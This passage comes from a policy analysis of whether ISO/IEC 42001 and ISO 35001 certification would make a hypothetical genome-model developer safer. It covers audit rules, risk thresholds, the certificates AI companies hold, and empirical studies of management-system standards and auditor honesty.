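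These safeguards are patchy. Of the 34 African countries that report at least one BSL-3 laboratory, 32 lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training requirements. The Armenian laboratory obtained its ISO 35001 certificate while Armenia was still drafting a biosafety law, although the laboratory had to follow other national rules. Outside authorities also disagree. For diagnostic work on Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus, Germany recommends the highest containment level, BSL-4, while the United States allows BSL-3 and Bulgaria recommends BSL-2.

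The WHO (2024) guide to laboratory risk assessment defines acceptable risk as risk that is considered acceptable and allows work to proceed in view of the expected benefit. This definition is nearly circular and does not specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. It also does not require the people who benefit to be the ones at risk.

### The case for leaving criteria open

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly argue that a general standard has to leave the criteria for accepting residual risk open. The same text applies to a spam filter, a hiring tool and a genome model, so a limit on expected deaths would be useless to most companies that use the standard. A technical committee also has no democratic mandate to decide how many deaths a society should tolerate. Dhiman points out that law or contract can supply the limits instead.

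Written criteria with a manager's approval also have some value in themselves. Company A's founder might hesitate before approving a document that accepts ten expected deaths a year. A written judgement is much easier to challenge than an unwritten one, because a funder could ask to see the document before paying for the next model, and an employee could object to it.

This works only if the criteria are specific and people outside the company can see them, and ISO/IEC 42001 guarantees neither. A founder who expected awkward questions could write "medium" instead of "ten expected deaths a year". Clause 6.1.3 requires some openness about controls but not about risk criteria, so a funder would have to make access to the criteria a condition of the grant.

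The reply also explains only why ISO/IEC 42001 contains no number. A general standard could still specify who chooses the number. For instance, it could require a company to get independent approval of its criteria whenever a system might cause mass casualties among people outside the company. This would not affect a spam-filter company, and the committee would not have to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

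### Thresholds set from outside

The debate about frontier AI (the most capable general models) offers several ways to set such limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds. A *risk threshold* is a direct limit on risk, such as a maximum increase in the likelihood of a certain amount of damage. A *capability threshold* specifies what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies use them to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds.

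The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, leave more to the developers. Each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and should do so with input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate. If it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. That promise is clearer than anything in clause 6.1.3, but the company still chooses the thresholds.

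The EU's AI Act relies largely on whether a system's intended purpose falls into a listed prohibited or high-risk category. A listed category is easier to check than a probability, but Dhiman warns that a system can be legally high-risk while a measurement in context finds a fairly modest residual risk, or the reverse. Dhiman recommends recording both verdicts and not letting one override the other. The high-risk areas that Dhiman names for stand-alone systems run from biometrics to migration and do not include biological design.

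Regulators of older industries have gone further and published numerical limits. For major industrial sites, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (2001) proposed in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people be treated as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Fifty deaths at that frequency make 0.01 expected deaths a year, which is also company B's limit. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that killed 100,000 people would be intolerable above 1 in 10 million a year. The frequency of company A's release would be 100 times that limit.

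The comparison is only rough, and the regulator did not propose this extension. Engineers at a chemical plant can draw on records of failed valves and past leaks, but nobody has comparable data on the misuse of genome models. A regulator that copied the number would therefore get estimates much less reliable than the limit. A developer could also reach almost any conclusion by adjusting its assumptions about how many attackers exist and how skilled they are.

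For the example developer, a capability threshold is therefore more practical. Rivera proposes that the US government define capabilities of concern with outside experts, and this is the closest proposal to what a genome company needs. A regulator or funder could specify a test, a maximum score and the further training that the tester must try before testing the model, since users will be able to train the published model themselves. Setting the maximum would still require judging what risk is acceptable, and the experts might get it wrong. But an auditor could check the score, and the founder who wanted to publish the weights would no longer decide what counted as a pass.

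## The certification audit and what a certificate states

A limit on a model's dangerous capabilities is useful only if somebody independent checks the result. For both standards, that is normally a *certification body*, a firm that audits organisations and issues certificates, and is paid by the organisations it audits. CEPA, a policy institute, points out that ISO writes the standards but does not inspect companies or award certificates. Other institutions and rules therefore exist to keep certification bodies competent and impartial, but they deal mostly with how to audit an organisation and give an auditor little help in judging a genome model.

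### From accreditation body to certified organisation

An *accreditation body* assesses certification bodies and formally recognises the competent ones. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another using the standard ISO/IEC 17011, according to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2026). The IAF used to manage the arrangements by which countries accept one another's accreditation of certification bodies. On 1 January 2026, a new organisation took over the work of the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories (ANAB, *Global Accreditation Cooperation*).

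Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is one example of this chain. In January 2025, it announced that Schellman had certified its AI management system (Anthropic, 2025). The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US accreditation body, had accredited Schellman, and ANAB's peers evaluate ANAB. Of these bodies, only Schellman had to audit Anthropic. According to CEPA, the UK's national accreditation body did not accredit its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, until January 2026.

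### The rules for certification bodies

ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including those for quality, AI and biorisk. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for audits against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO sells both standards, but India's accreditation board, NABCB, reprints most of their clauses in a checklist for its assessors, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

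Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body must not sell management consultancy or carry out its clients' internal audits, and the people who audit a client must not also decide whether to certify it. ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban on consultancy to AI, information security, data protection and risk management. It also bars the certification body from recommending specific solutions for a client's AI systems. An auditor could tell the example developer that it has too little evidence for rating misuse "very unlikely", but not which test to run. These limits protect the auditor's independence, but a small company without a virologist will have to get advice elsewhere.

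ISO/IEC 42006 also makes it harder for a developer to leave its riskiest activity out of the certified scope. The developer still proposes the scope under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certification body must ensure that it includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". If the example developer proposed a scope of design, training and testing, the certification body would have good grounds to ask that the scope also cover publication of the weights. The certification body must also ensure that the risk assessment covers links to activities outside the scope, so the assessment ought to include the founders' decision to publish even if they make it separately.

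Much then depends on what the certification body considers significant. A body that saw the company as an ordinary software firm might not object. An unaccredited body might not follow ISO/IEC 42006 at all, so a funder has good reason to insist on an accredited certificate. Certificates issued before July 2025, including Anthropic's first, predate that standard.

The certification body also needs insurance or an equivalent arrangement that covers injury, property damage and financial loss in proportion to its clients' turnover. According to a note, the possible damage also depends on the clients' AI systems. But a 30-person company's turnover has little to do with how many people its genome model could harm, so the rule is unlikely to make a certification body insure against a catastrophe.

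### Document review and main audit

ISO/IEC 17021-1 divides the initial audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review documents, which for the example developer would include the AI policy, the scope, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability. The certification body reads the auditors' report before deciding whether to proceed to stage 2. It must also confirm that the stage 2 team has the necessary competence, and this check could reveal that no one on the team knows biology.

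A company can decline to show the auditors sensitive material, such as source code or raw data. The certification body then has to judge whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit cannot take place until the two sides agree on access. The example developer might reasonably hesitate to show outsiders which viral designs its model handled best, but an auditor checking the misuse assessment would need those results.

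In stage 2, the auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records. One aim under ISO/IEC 42006 is to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". If the example developer requires two people to approve any copying of the weights, the auditors could ask for last month's approvals and check that each has two names. They check only a sample, and at the closing meeting they must warn the client that this leaves some uncertainty.

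### Nonconformities and the decision

When auditors find a fault, they must record it against a specific requirement and set out the evidence. They discuss it with the client but must not suggest a cause or a solution. A shallow misuse assessment is harder to record in this way than a missing signature.

Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the client's plan to correct it, so the client can be certified before fixing the fault.

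If the audit evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, the lead auditor must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certification body, which may change or end the audit. The certification body generally may not tell anyone else about a client without the client's written consent, unless the law requires it. An auditor who learned that the example developer was about to publish a dangerous model could refuse to recommend certification, but might therefore not be free to warn a government.

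### Surveillance and renewal

Certificates normally run in three-year cycles. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year except the year of renewal, and the first must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify. These audits need not cover the whole system, but they must cover the internal audits, the management review, complaints, changes and the correction of earlier faults. Before the certificate expires, the auditors assess the whole system again.

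This schedule suits an organisation that does similar work every year. The example developer might receive its certificate in January and publish its weights in March, and the auditors might not return until the following January. If they then found that the company had skipped its own release review, the certification body could suspend or withdraw the certificate, but the weights would remain public.

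Two other rules might bring the auditors back sooner. A certified client must tell the certification body, without delay, about changes that could affect whether its system still meets the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new key staff and major changes to the system, but not the release of a risky product. Outsiders can complain to the certification body, which must then consider whether the client's system is working and can audit the client at short notice. A biosecurity researcher who had seen a worrying pre-release version could use this route, but it would probably be too slow to stop a release planned for the same week.

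### The Armenian laboratory's certificate

*Implementation of a Biorisk Management System in Armenia for ISO 35001:2019 Certification*, a paper by two staff members of the country's Reference Laboratory for Especially Dangerous Pathogens, describes the laboratory's ISO 35001 audit. The laboratory diagnoses animal diseases, including some that people can catch. In the initial gap analysis, a consultant compared its practices with 54 requirements. The laboratory fully met six, partly met 35 and did not meet 13. Of the six requirements on planning, it partly met one and did not meet five.

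Some of the scores are hard to understand. For example, the consultant gave full marks for the biorisk management committee but also recommended establishing one.

Over the next year or so, the laboratory completed 11 documents, including a biosafety plan, a biosecurity plan and a method for assessing biorisks. Its staff took 40 training courses through a US defence programme that had also helped with the building. Managers had hesitated over the cost of supplies and repeated audits, and some staff had feared a heavier workload. They were persuaded when they realised they were already doing most of the work and mainly had to do it more systematically and document it.

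Bureau Veritas then audited the laboratory over three days in 2022, entirely by video call. The article calls Bureau Veritas an accreditation agency, but it was acting as a certification body. The auditors spent 25 April on stage 1 and found a few nonconformities in the documents, which the laboratory had to correct before stage 2. Stage 2 took two more days, at six or seven hours a day. The auditors confirmed the corrections and concluded that the system met ISO 35001. The laboratory received its certificate that year and passed its first annual audit in 2023.

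The article, published in 2025, still lists important work as unfinished. The laboratory needs one risk assessment method that all its staff use, and clearly defined roles for its committee and its biorisk adviser. It also lacks a full health programme for workers. The article says the laboratory did not meet the requirements on employee health and vaccination because Armenia did not yet have the necessary laws.

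It is not clear how this fits with the auditors' conclusion. They may have treated the gaps as minor nonconformities that the laboratory could fix later, or the article may partly describe the situation before the audit. The laboratory had a document on assessing biorisks by the time it was certified, but three years later its staff did not consider the matter settled.

The case shows that preparing for certification can lead a laboratory to do important work it had neglected, such as developing a method for assessing biorisks. It also shows that a laboratory can be certified despite substantial gaps.

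The article does not compare accidents or near misses before and after certification, so it cannot show that the laboratory became safer. Its authors also had an obvious interest in the project's success, and the laboratory had foreign funding and training that other laboratories may lack. One case also cannot show whether a different certification body would have reached the same conclusion, especially if its auditors had visited in person. An audit by video call is less reliable for a laboratory, where an auditor may want to try a door or inspect a waste tank, than for a company that works only on computers.

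### What auditors test

Auditors test whether a process exists, whether people follow it and whether managers review it. They do not test whether a model is safe. For the example developer, the difference looks like this:

| The auditors check whether | They do not establish whether |
|---|---|
| The company has a documented method for assessing misuse | The method would find a dangerous capability |
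| It applied the method to this model | The result is correct |
| A designated manager accepted the remaining risk | The people exposed to that risk would accept it |
| Management reviews the system and corrects faults | Anyone has misused the published weights |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) similarly criticizes ISO/IEC 42001 for auditing whether management processes exist, but not whether the staff understand what they are building. This is a little too harsh, since the standard requires competent staff and stage 2 covers what they do in practice. But an auditor can accept qualifications and training records as evidence of competence. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question developers, who would answer without AI help, and to halt work that nobody can explain.

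Auditors can, to some extent, examine results as well as procedures by checking the company's objectives. Under ISO/IEC 42006, they must determine whether the company has achieved the objectives it set for its AI management system. If the example developer's objective were to keep the released model below a stated score on a stated test of viral design, the auditors would have to ask for the score. A funder could require the developer to set such an objective.

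ISO/IEC 23894 cannot fill the gap because it is guidance, and nobody can be certified against it. The AI auditing rules mention it only as something the audit team should know about. An auditor who knows it well may still ask better questions.

### Do auditors need to know any biology?

The competence rules do not mention biology. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have education or training equivalent to university level and at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of relevant training and experience of earlier audits. An audit leader should have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits count instead. This concession is understandable because BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025)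 describes a new certification market. However, the person leading an audit of a genome company may have spent most of their career in information security.

Other parts of the rules could require auditors to know some biology. Each member of the audit team must know the general terminology, processes, technologies and risks of the client's business sector. For a company that sells or publishes genome models, a fair reading of this requirement would include some knowledge of biology and biosecurity. The certification body must also set competence criteria for the client's "technical area", which it can define by the type of AI, such as data mining, by the application, such as healthcare, or by both. It could send a team of data scientists if it classified the example developer's work as data mining, but it could hardly justify that choice if it classified the work as genome design.

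A team without this knowledge can bring a technical expert, such as a virologist. The expert can advise the auditors but cannot audit, and must be accompanied by an auditor. This is probably the most practical option, since few virologists will have four years' experience in information technology. But the certification body decides what expertise it needs, and the example developer would have little reason to object if nobody on the team knew enough biology to question its work.

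According to its contents list, ISO/IEC (2025) devotes about 14 pages to its two annexes on calculating audit time and about three to specific technical competence requirements, which suggests that the committee put more effort into audit time. Audit length matters, particularly when a client wants to pay for a shorter one, but extra days would not help auditors who did not know what to ask about viral genomes.

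For ISO 35001, the general rules likewise leave the certification body to set criteria for each type of management system and technical area, unless more specific rules exist. The general rules do not mention biology, although one would expect the auditor of a pathogen laboratory to know some.

### Certificates that AI developers hold

CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Some certified companies, including IBM, Microsoft and the software company Oracle, describe the scope of their certificates on their own web pages. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports the certification of two further Microsoft products. Bodkin and colleagues checked IAF's public register for Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026.

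| Company | Stated scope or certified products |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Claude language models, their deployment, and supporting AI research and development |
| OpenAI | Development and deployment of its models and products |
| IBM | Granite, its family of open models |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; Azure AI Foundry Models; Security Copilot |
| Oracle | Separate management systems for cloud AI, health, life sciences and online business software |

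The certificates' scopes vary. Anthropic's and OpenAI's include development, whereas some of Microsoft's and Oracle's cover particular services. Companies' own pages can be incomplete. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists security and privacy frameworks but not ISO/IEC 42001, even though the register shows a certificate for the company.

IBM is the closest parallel to the example developer because it publishes the weights of its Granite models. IBM reports that the certification process took less than three months and found no nonconformities. This shows that a developer that publishes model weights can be certified, and that a company with well-organised processes can be certified quickly. But Granite models are general AI models, and IBM is a very large company that had worked with the same certification body before, so its result is weak evidence of how auditors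 would treat a small company's genome model.

None of the scopes in the table names a biological design model. OpenAI's is broad enough to include one if the company developed it under the certified system. Oracle's certificate is for life sciences, but it covers software that helps companies run clinical trials, such as Oracle Clinical Suite and Remote Data Capture. It is unclear whether any specialist developer of biological design models holds a certificate.

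A funder can ask the certification body about a developer's certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the body must confirm the certificate's validity, standard and scope, except in rare cases where the developer has asked the body to limit access. The certificate must identify the developer, the standard, the scope and the relevant dates. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it must also give the version of the statement of applicability, so a funder can ask the developer for that version.

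A developer does not have to share its statement of applicability. Bodkin and colleagues note that the statements behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's certificates are not public. Outsiders can therefore see that the companies have certified management systems but not which controls they chose or left out.

### System certification, product certification and laboratory tests

Certifying a developer's management system does not certify its products. ISO/IEC 42006 requires an AI certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Under the general rules, a client must not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or imply that the certification body has approved the product. The example developer could mention its certified management system on its website, but it should not put the mark beside the download button in a way that suggests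 the model itself is certified.

Companies do not always keep this distinction clear. Anthropic says its certificate validates that it has a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, which is roughly accurate. IBM says its certificate validates that Granite "aligns with internationally recognized best practices for safe and responsible AI". Most readers would take this as a claim about the models, but an audit of a management system cannot establish that the models are safe.

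Product certification and laboratory testing would require other evidence:

| | Management system certification | Product certification | Laboratory testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How an organisation works | Whether a product meets a specification | How an item performs in a defined test |
| Result | A certificate for the organisation | A certificate for the product | A report with measurements |
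| Possible statement for the genome model | The developer has a system for assessing misuse before release | This version meets the agreed limits on dangerous capabilities | This version got a stated score on a stated test |
| What it would need | ISO/IEC 42001, which exists | An agreed specification and limits | A reliable test and a competent laboratory |

Accreditors also treat laboratories separately from certification. The UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, describes separate international committees for laboratories, inspection, and certification and verification. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, clients may not put a management system certification mark on laboratory test reports, because a well-run organisation can still produce a wrong measurement.

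In a pathogen laboratory, equipment checks complement the audit of the management system. The Armenian gap analysis found no arrangements for accredited laboratories to calibrate and certify the equipment. An auditor could ask whether the laboratory had such arrangements, but somebody still had to test each machine to see whether it worked.

A genome model is in some ways easier to test than a machine. Copies of its weights are identical, so a laboratory could test one copy and apply the result to all of them. The result would not cover copies that users had trained further, so the laboratory's report would have to identify the exact version tested.

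Even a good test result would apply only to the version tested. If the example developer released a new model next year, its management system would determine whether the company repeated the test, who saw the result and whether a bad score could stop the release. A funder might therefore reasonably ask for both a test report on the weights and a certificate for the company.

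## Evidence on whether certification reduces risk

A funder who asks the example developer for a certificate presumably hopes that certified developers cause less harm than others. Testing this requires comparing outcomes at certified organisations with outcomes at similar uncertified ones, which an audit of one company cannot do. Researchers have made such comparisons for older management system standards on workplace safety and pollution. Two Indonesian studies of ISO 35001 instead measured how closely laboratories follow the standard.

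### Checklist scores in Indonesia

In May and June 2020, two overlapping teams assessed Indonesian laboratories against the same 202 items, drawn from clauses 4 to 10 of ISO 35001. Lestari and colleagues studied the eight laboratories of a private clinical referral centre that could run about 130,000 tests a month. *Analysis of Bio-Risk Management System Implementation in Indonesian Higher Education Laboratory* (Bowolaksono, Lestari and colleagues, 2021) covers one university, where 11 of the 214 laboratories met the study's criterion of using biological materials. An item earned one point for documented practice, half a point for partial or undocumented practice, and no points if the assessors saw no evidence.

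| Clause | Clinical centre (average) | University laboratories (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | 64.3% | 14–71% |
| 5 Leadership | 75% | 16–28% |
| 6 Planning | 90.9% | 0–55% |
| 7 Support | 82.7% | 36–78% |
| 8 Operation | 93% | 60–80% |
| 9 Performance evaluation | 87% | 9–15% |
| 10 Improvement | 92.3% | 4–88% |
| All items | 84% | 33–58% |

(The university's range for clause 9 comes from the article's text. Its table gives other figures, which seem to repeat those for clause 10.)

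Only two of the university laboratories scored above 50%, the threshold both teams used for a good score. Both teams took that threshold from an earlier paper because ISO 35001 doesn't set one. The clinical centre already held certificates for quality and for health and safety at work, so it had much of the general management system in place. Its eight laboratories also share their management and got almost identical scores, so they are closer to one observation than to eight.

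These scores measure documents and practices. Neither article reports counts of infections, spills or releases, so a laboratory that scored 84% may have had more accidents than one that scored 35%. Neither article compares laboratories with and without an ISO 35001 certificate. Both teams warn that self-assessment could have biased their results.

Another weakness of the scoring is that every item counts equally. The checklist has 32 items on roles, responsibilities and authorities but only three on the inventory of biological materials, so a laboratory can gain far more points by defining staff roles than by knowing which pathogens it holds. Some scores are also hard to reconcile with the articles' own findings. Bowolaksono and colleagues report that no university laboratory had an emergency programme specifically for biological incidents, yet eight of the 11 laboratories scored 7 out of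 8 on emergency planning. The clinical centre scored 7 out of 8 on internal audit, although it had not carried out internal audits that conformed to ISO 35001.

The university laboratories did fairly well on daily operation. Their worst gaps were in management, and nine of the 11 scored zero on having a biorisk policy. Before its certification, the Armenian laboratory similarly had good locks but no formal risk assessment. For laboratories like these, preparing for a certificate would mostly mean adding policies, committees, audits and reviews. The checklist does not measure whether those additions prevent accidents.

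### Why outcome data are scarce

*Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (Decroly, Berche and colleagues, 2026) finds that ISO 35001 offers little guidance on how to quantify risk or how well different mitigation measures work. It still describes the standard as a thorough framework when laboratories combine it with a 2024 ISO document on the competence of biorisk advisers. The article is a Perspective by 20 experts, not a systematic review, so these findings are informed opinion.

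They add that relatively few institutions have implemented either document, so a researcher would have a small sample. Accidents are also rare, and "vanishingly rare" in well-managed laboratories at the highest containment level. Decroly and colleagues therefore want a secure platform on which laboratories can share information about accidents, incidents and near misses. Data on near misses would be particularly useful because they are more common than accidents. INTERCEPTOR, an international project of high-containment laboratories, is taking steps towards such a platform.

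Another problem with ISO/IEC 42001 is that it is new, so even the earliest certified companies have less than three years of records since certification. The accounts of certification at IBM and StackAware don't compare harm before and after. A researcher making that comparison would first have to choose which harm to count. Data leaks might be common enough to count in a few years, but misuse of genome models almost certainly would not be.

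### Workplace injuries and OHSAS 18001

Better evidence comes from OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. It was the basis for ISO 45001, which ISO 35001 borrows from, so the standards are fairly closely related.

Such research is difficult mainly because careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, and they would then have fewer accidents than other firms even if certification changed nothing. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found this selection effect in the United States, where workplaces that sought OHSAS 18001 certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

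To separate selection from the effect of certification, they combined certification bodies' records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data for individual workplaces. They paired each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared the trends. Suppose, to take invented figures, that yearly injuries fell from 10 to 7 at a certified factory and from 10 to 9 at its match. The estimated effect is then:

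(7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2 injuries a year

The second bracket removes the effect of whatever was making all such factories safer at the time. By this method, certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

According to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, the study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces. BSI, which sells certification, overstates the result by treating it as conclusive proof, because matching can account only for differences that appear in the data. If a factory hired a new safety-minded manager who both applied for the certificate and replaced the dangerous machines, the estimated effect of certification would include the effect of replacing the machines. Still, the study compares trends, which makes it much better evidence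 than a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), a larger Spanish study, shows that simply comparing certified and uncertified firms can be confusing. It used a national survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. Managers reported their firms' accidents over the previous two years, and the researchers checked the answers against outside data where they could.

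| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Of these three differences, only the one for fatal accidents was statistically significant, and on that measure certified firms did worse. After the researchers allowed for sector and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents, but the whole model explained less than 5% of the variation between firms.

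Certification is unlikely to make deaths about twelve times as common. The difference in fatal accidents was significant in only one sector, mining and general manufacturing. The researchers also seem to have averaged the accident rates of individual firms. If so, and if every firm counted equally, a single death at a certified firm with one employee would have added about 0.5 to the certified average, nearly the whole gap between certified and uncertified firms. The rarer the accident, the more a few cases can distort the result, even in a survey of more than 5,000 firms.

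The Spanish survey also found the opposite selection pattern from the American study. Certificates were most common in dangerous sectors such as building, where 45% of firms had one, compared with 29% in public administration and education. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in risky trades seek certificates partly to look legitimate. Both findings could be true if dangerous industries seek certification more often, but the safer firms within each industry seek it first. The Spanish survey covers only one period, so it cannot show whether firms became safer after certification.

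Other results are mixed. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, 2014) studied 211 listed American manufacturers and found that safety improved more after certification than they would otherwise have expected. The improvement was larger at firms with complex and tightly linked operations. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, in a survey of earlier work, cite studies that found fewer accidents at 149 Spanish and 37 Croatian companies, and very small studies in Colombia and Iran that found no clear effect.

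This evidence makes a modest reduction in ordinary injuries plausible. I give the most weight to the American matched study, though the effect may be a different size elsewhere.

### Pollution and ISO 14001

The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is also cautiously positive. *Covenants with weak swords* covers more than 3,000 American facilities that count as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the standard has weak monitoring and sanctions. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations.

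*The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) examined toxic releases by American makers of transport equipment. To account for selection, it used an instrumental variable, which affects whether a firm gets certified but has no other influence on its pollution. The method works only if that second condition holds, which researchers usually have to argue for and cannot fully test. An earlier version, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, found a reduction in on-site releases among the top 10% of manufacturing sites but none in off-site releases. Certification may therefore help most where there is most to clean up, and it may improve what happens on a firm's premises without improving what happens beyond them, where almost all of the example developer's problem lies.

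### Certificates without the system

A firm can also obtain a certificate and then largely ignore the management system it covers. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on their customers' preferences, how closely customers monitored them, the penalties they expected from customers, and their own capabilities. A funder who asks the example developer for its misuse assessment every year is therefore likely to get more from the certificate than one who only files it.

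Surveys that ask firms about their own efforts can easily miss this problem. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, a study of 4,202 Danish workplaces, found that those with a certified health and safety system reported doing more for safety than those without, but it did not compare injuries. The certified workplaces may well have been doing more, but they had also just spent months learning to describe their efforts in the standard's terms.

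Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues argue that such standards help only when managers and employees make them part of daily work. This is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because a funder cannot easily tell from outside whether a firm has done so. The auditor is supposed to find out, so the auditor's incentives matter.

### When the audited firm pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on those incentives comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the existing rules, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator.

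Audit teams already needed technical qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their approval. Despite these safeguards, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what the researchers estimated proper measurements would cost.

The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new arrangement that differed in four ways:

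- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Engineers also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could see how honest its auditors had been. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

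The new arrangement reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the improvement. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above them.

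Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries.

"Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" names ISO 14001 certification as another market in which the audited firm pays the auditor, and the same is true of ISO/IEC 42001. The 29% rate of false audits in Gujarat can't be applied directly to AI audits, because accreditation bodies oversee certification bodies, and a large certification body has a reputation to lose. But Gujarat's auditors also worked under sensible rules and still invented readings that suited their clients. A funder should therefore take only limited reassurance from the accreditation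 rules unless somebody independently repeats part of the auditors' work.

This approach would be harder to repeat for an AI management system than for a chimney. Engineers could measure pollution and tell who was wrong, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether the example developer's misuse assessment is adequate, and neither could prove the other wrong. Test scores are an exception, because if the developer had to report its model's score on a specified test, a second laboratory could run the same test on the same weights and compare the results.

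### What carries over to rare, deliberate misuse

Injury studies work because injuries are common. Suppose that certification really did reduce the misuse of biological design models by 20%, the figure that Viswanathan and colleagues found for injuries. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a study of two equally large groups of developers would need roughly this many incidents in the uncertified group:

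(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/0.8) ÷ (ln 0.8)² ≈ 350

The study would need about 630 serious biological attacks in total, including about 280 in the certified group. The simple formula behind these figures assumes that incidents are independent and that the groups are otherwise alike, and a real study would probably need more.

A record with no attacks would also be weak evidence of low risk. In the invented example of two companies, each release carried a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than that would require about 300,000 years without a catastrophe, added up across all developers. With 1,000 similar developers, that would take 300 years.

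Fewer common accidents do not necessarily mean a lower risk of rare ones. A firm that reduces cuts and falls may do nothing to prevent an explosion that could kill everyone on site, because the two have different causes. Similarly, fewer data leaks or bad predictions at the example developer would not show that its model is harder to misuse.

Studies that compare trends at certified and uncertified firms assume that certifying one firm does not affect the others. That assumption is reasonable for factory injuries but much less so for deliberate misuse of biological design models, because an attacker who finds one model unhelpful can download another. If certified developers made their models safer and attackers moved to uncertified models, the comparison would show a large benefit even though the number of attacks had stayed the same.

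Certification probably prevents injuries in factories because a factory sees its accidents, looks for the causes and changes how people work. The example developer can do little of this once its weights are public. The evidence from factories is therefore more relevant to what happens before release, such as whether staff run the tests they are supposed to run, than to what happens later.

The selection effect may be more useful to a funder than to a researcher, because a funder choosing between two developers wants to know which is more careful, whether or not certification made it so. The American injury data suggest that a certificate can be a sign of greater care. But it would be a weaker sign if developers of the riskiest models sought certificates to reassure critics, as firms in dangerous trades seem to do in Spain. Certification would also do nothing about a reckless developer who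 never applied.

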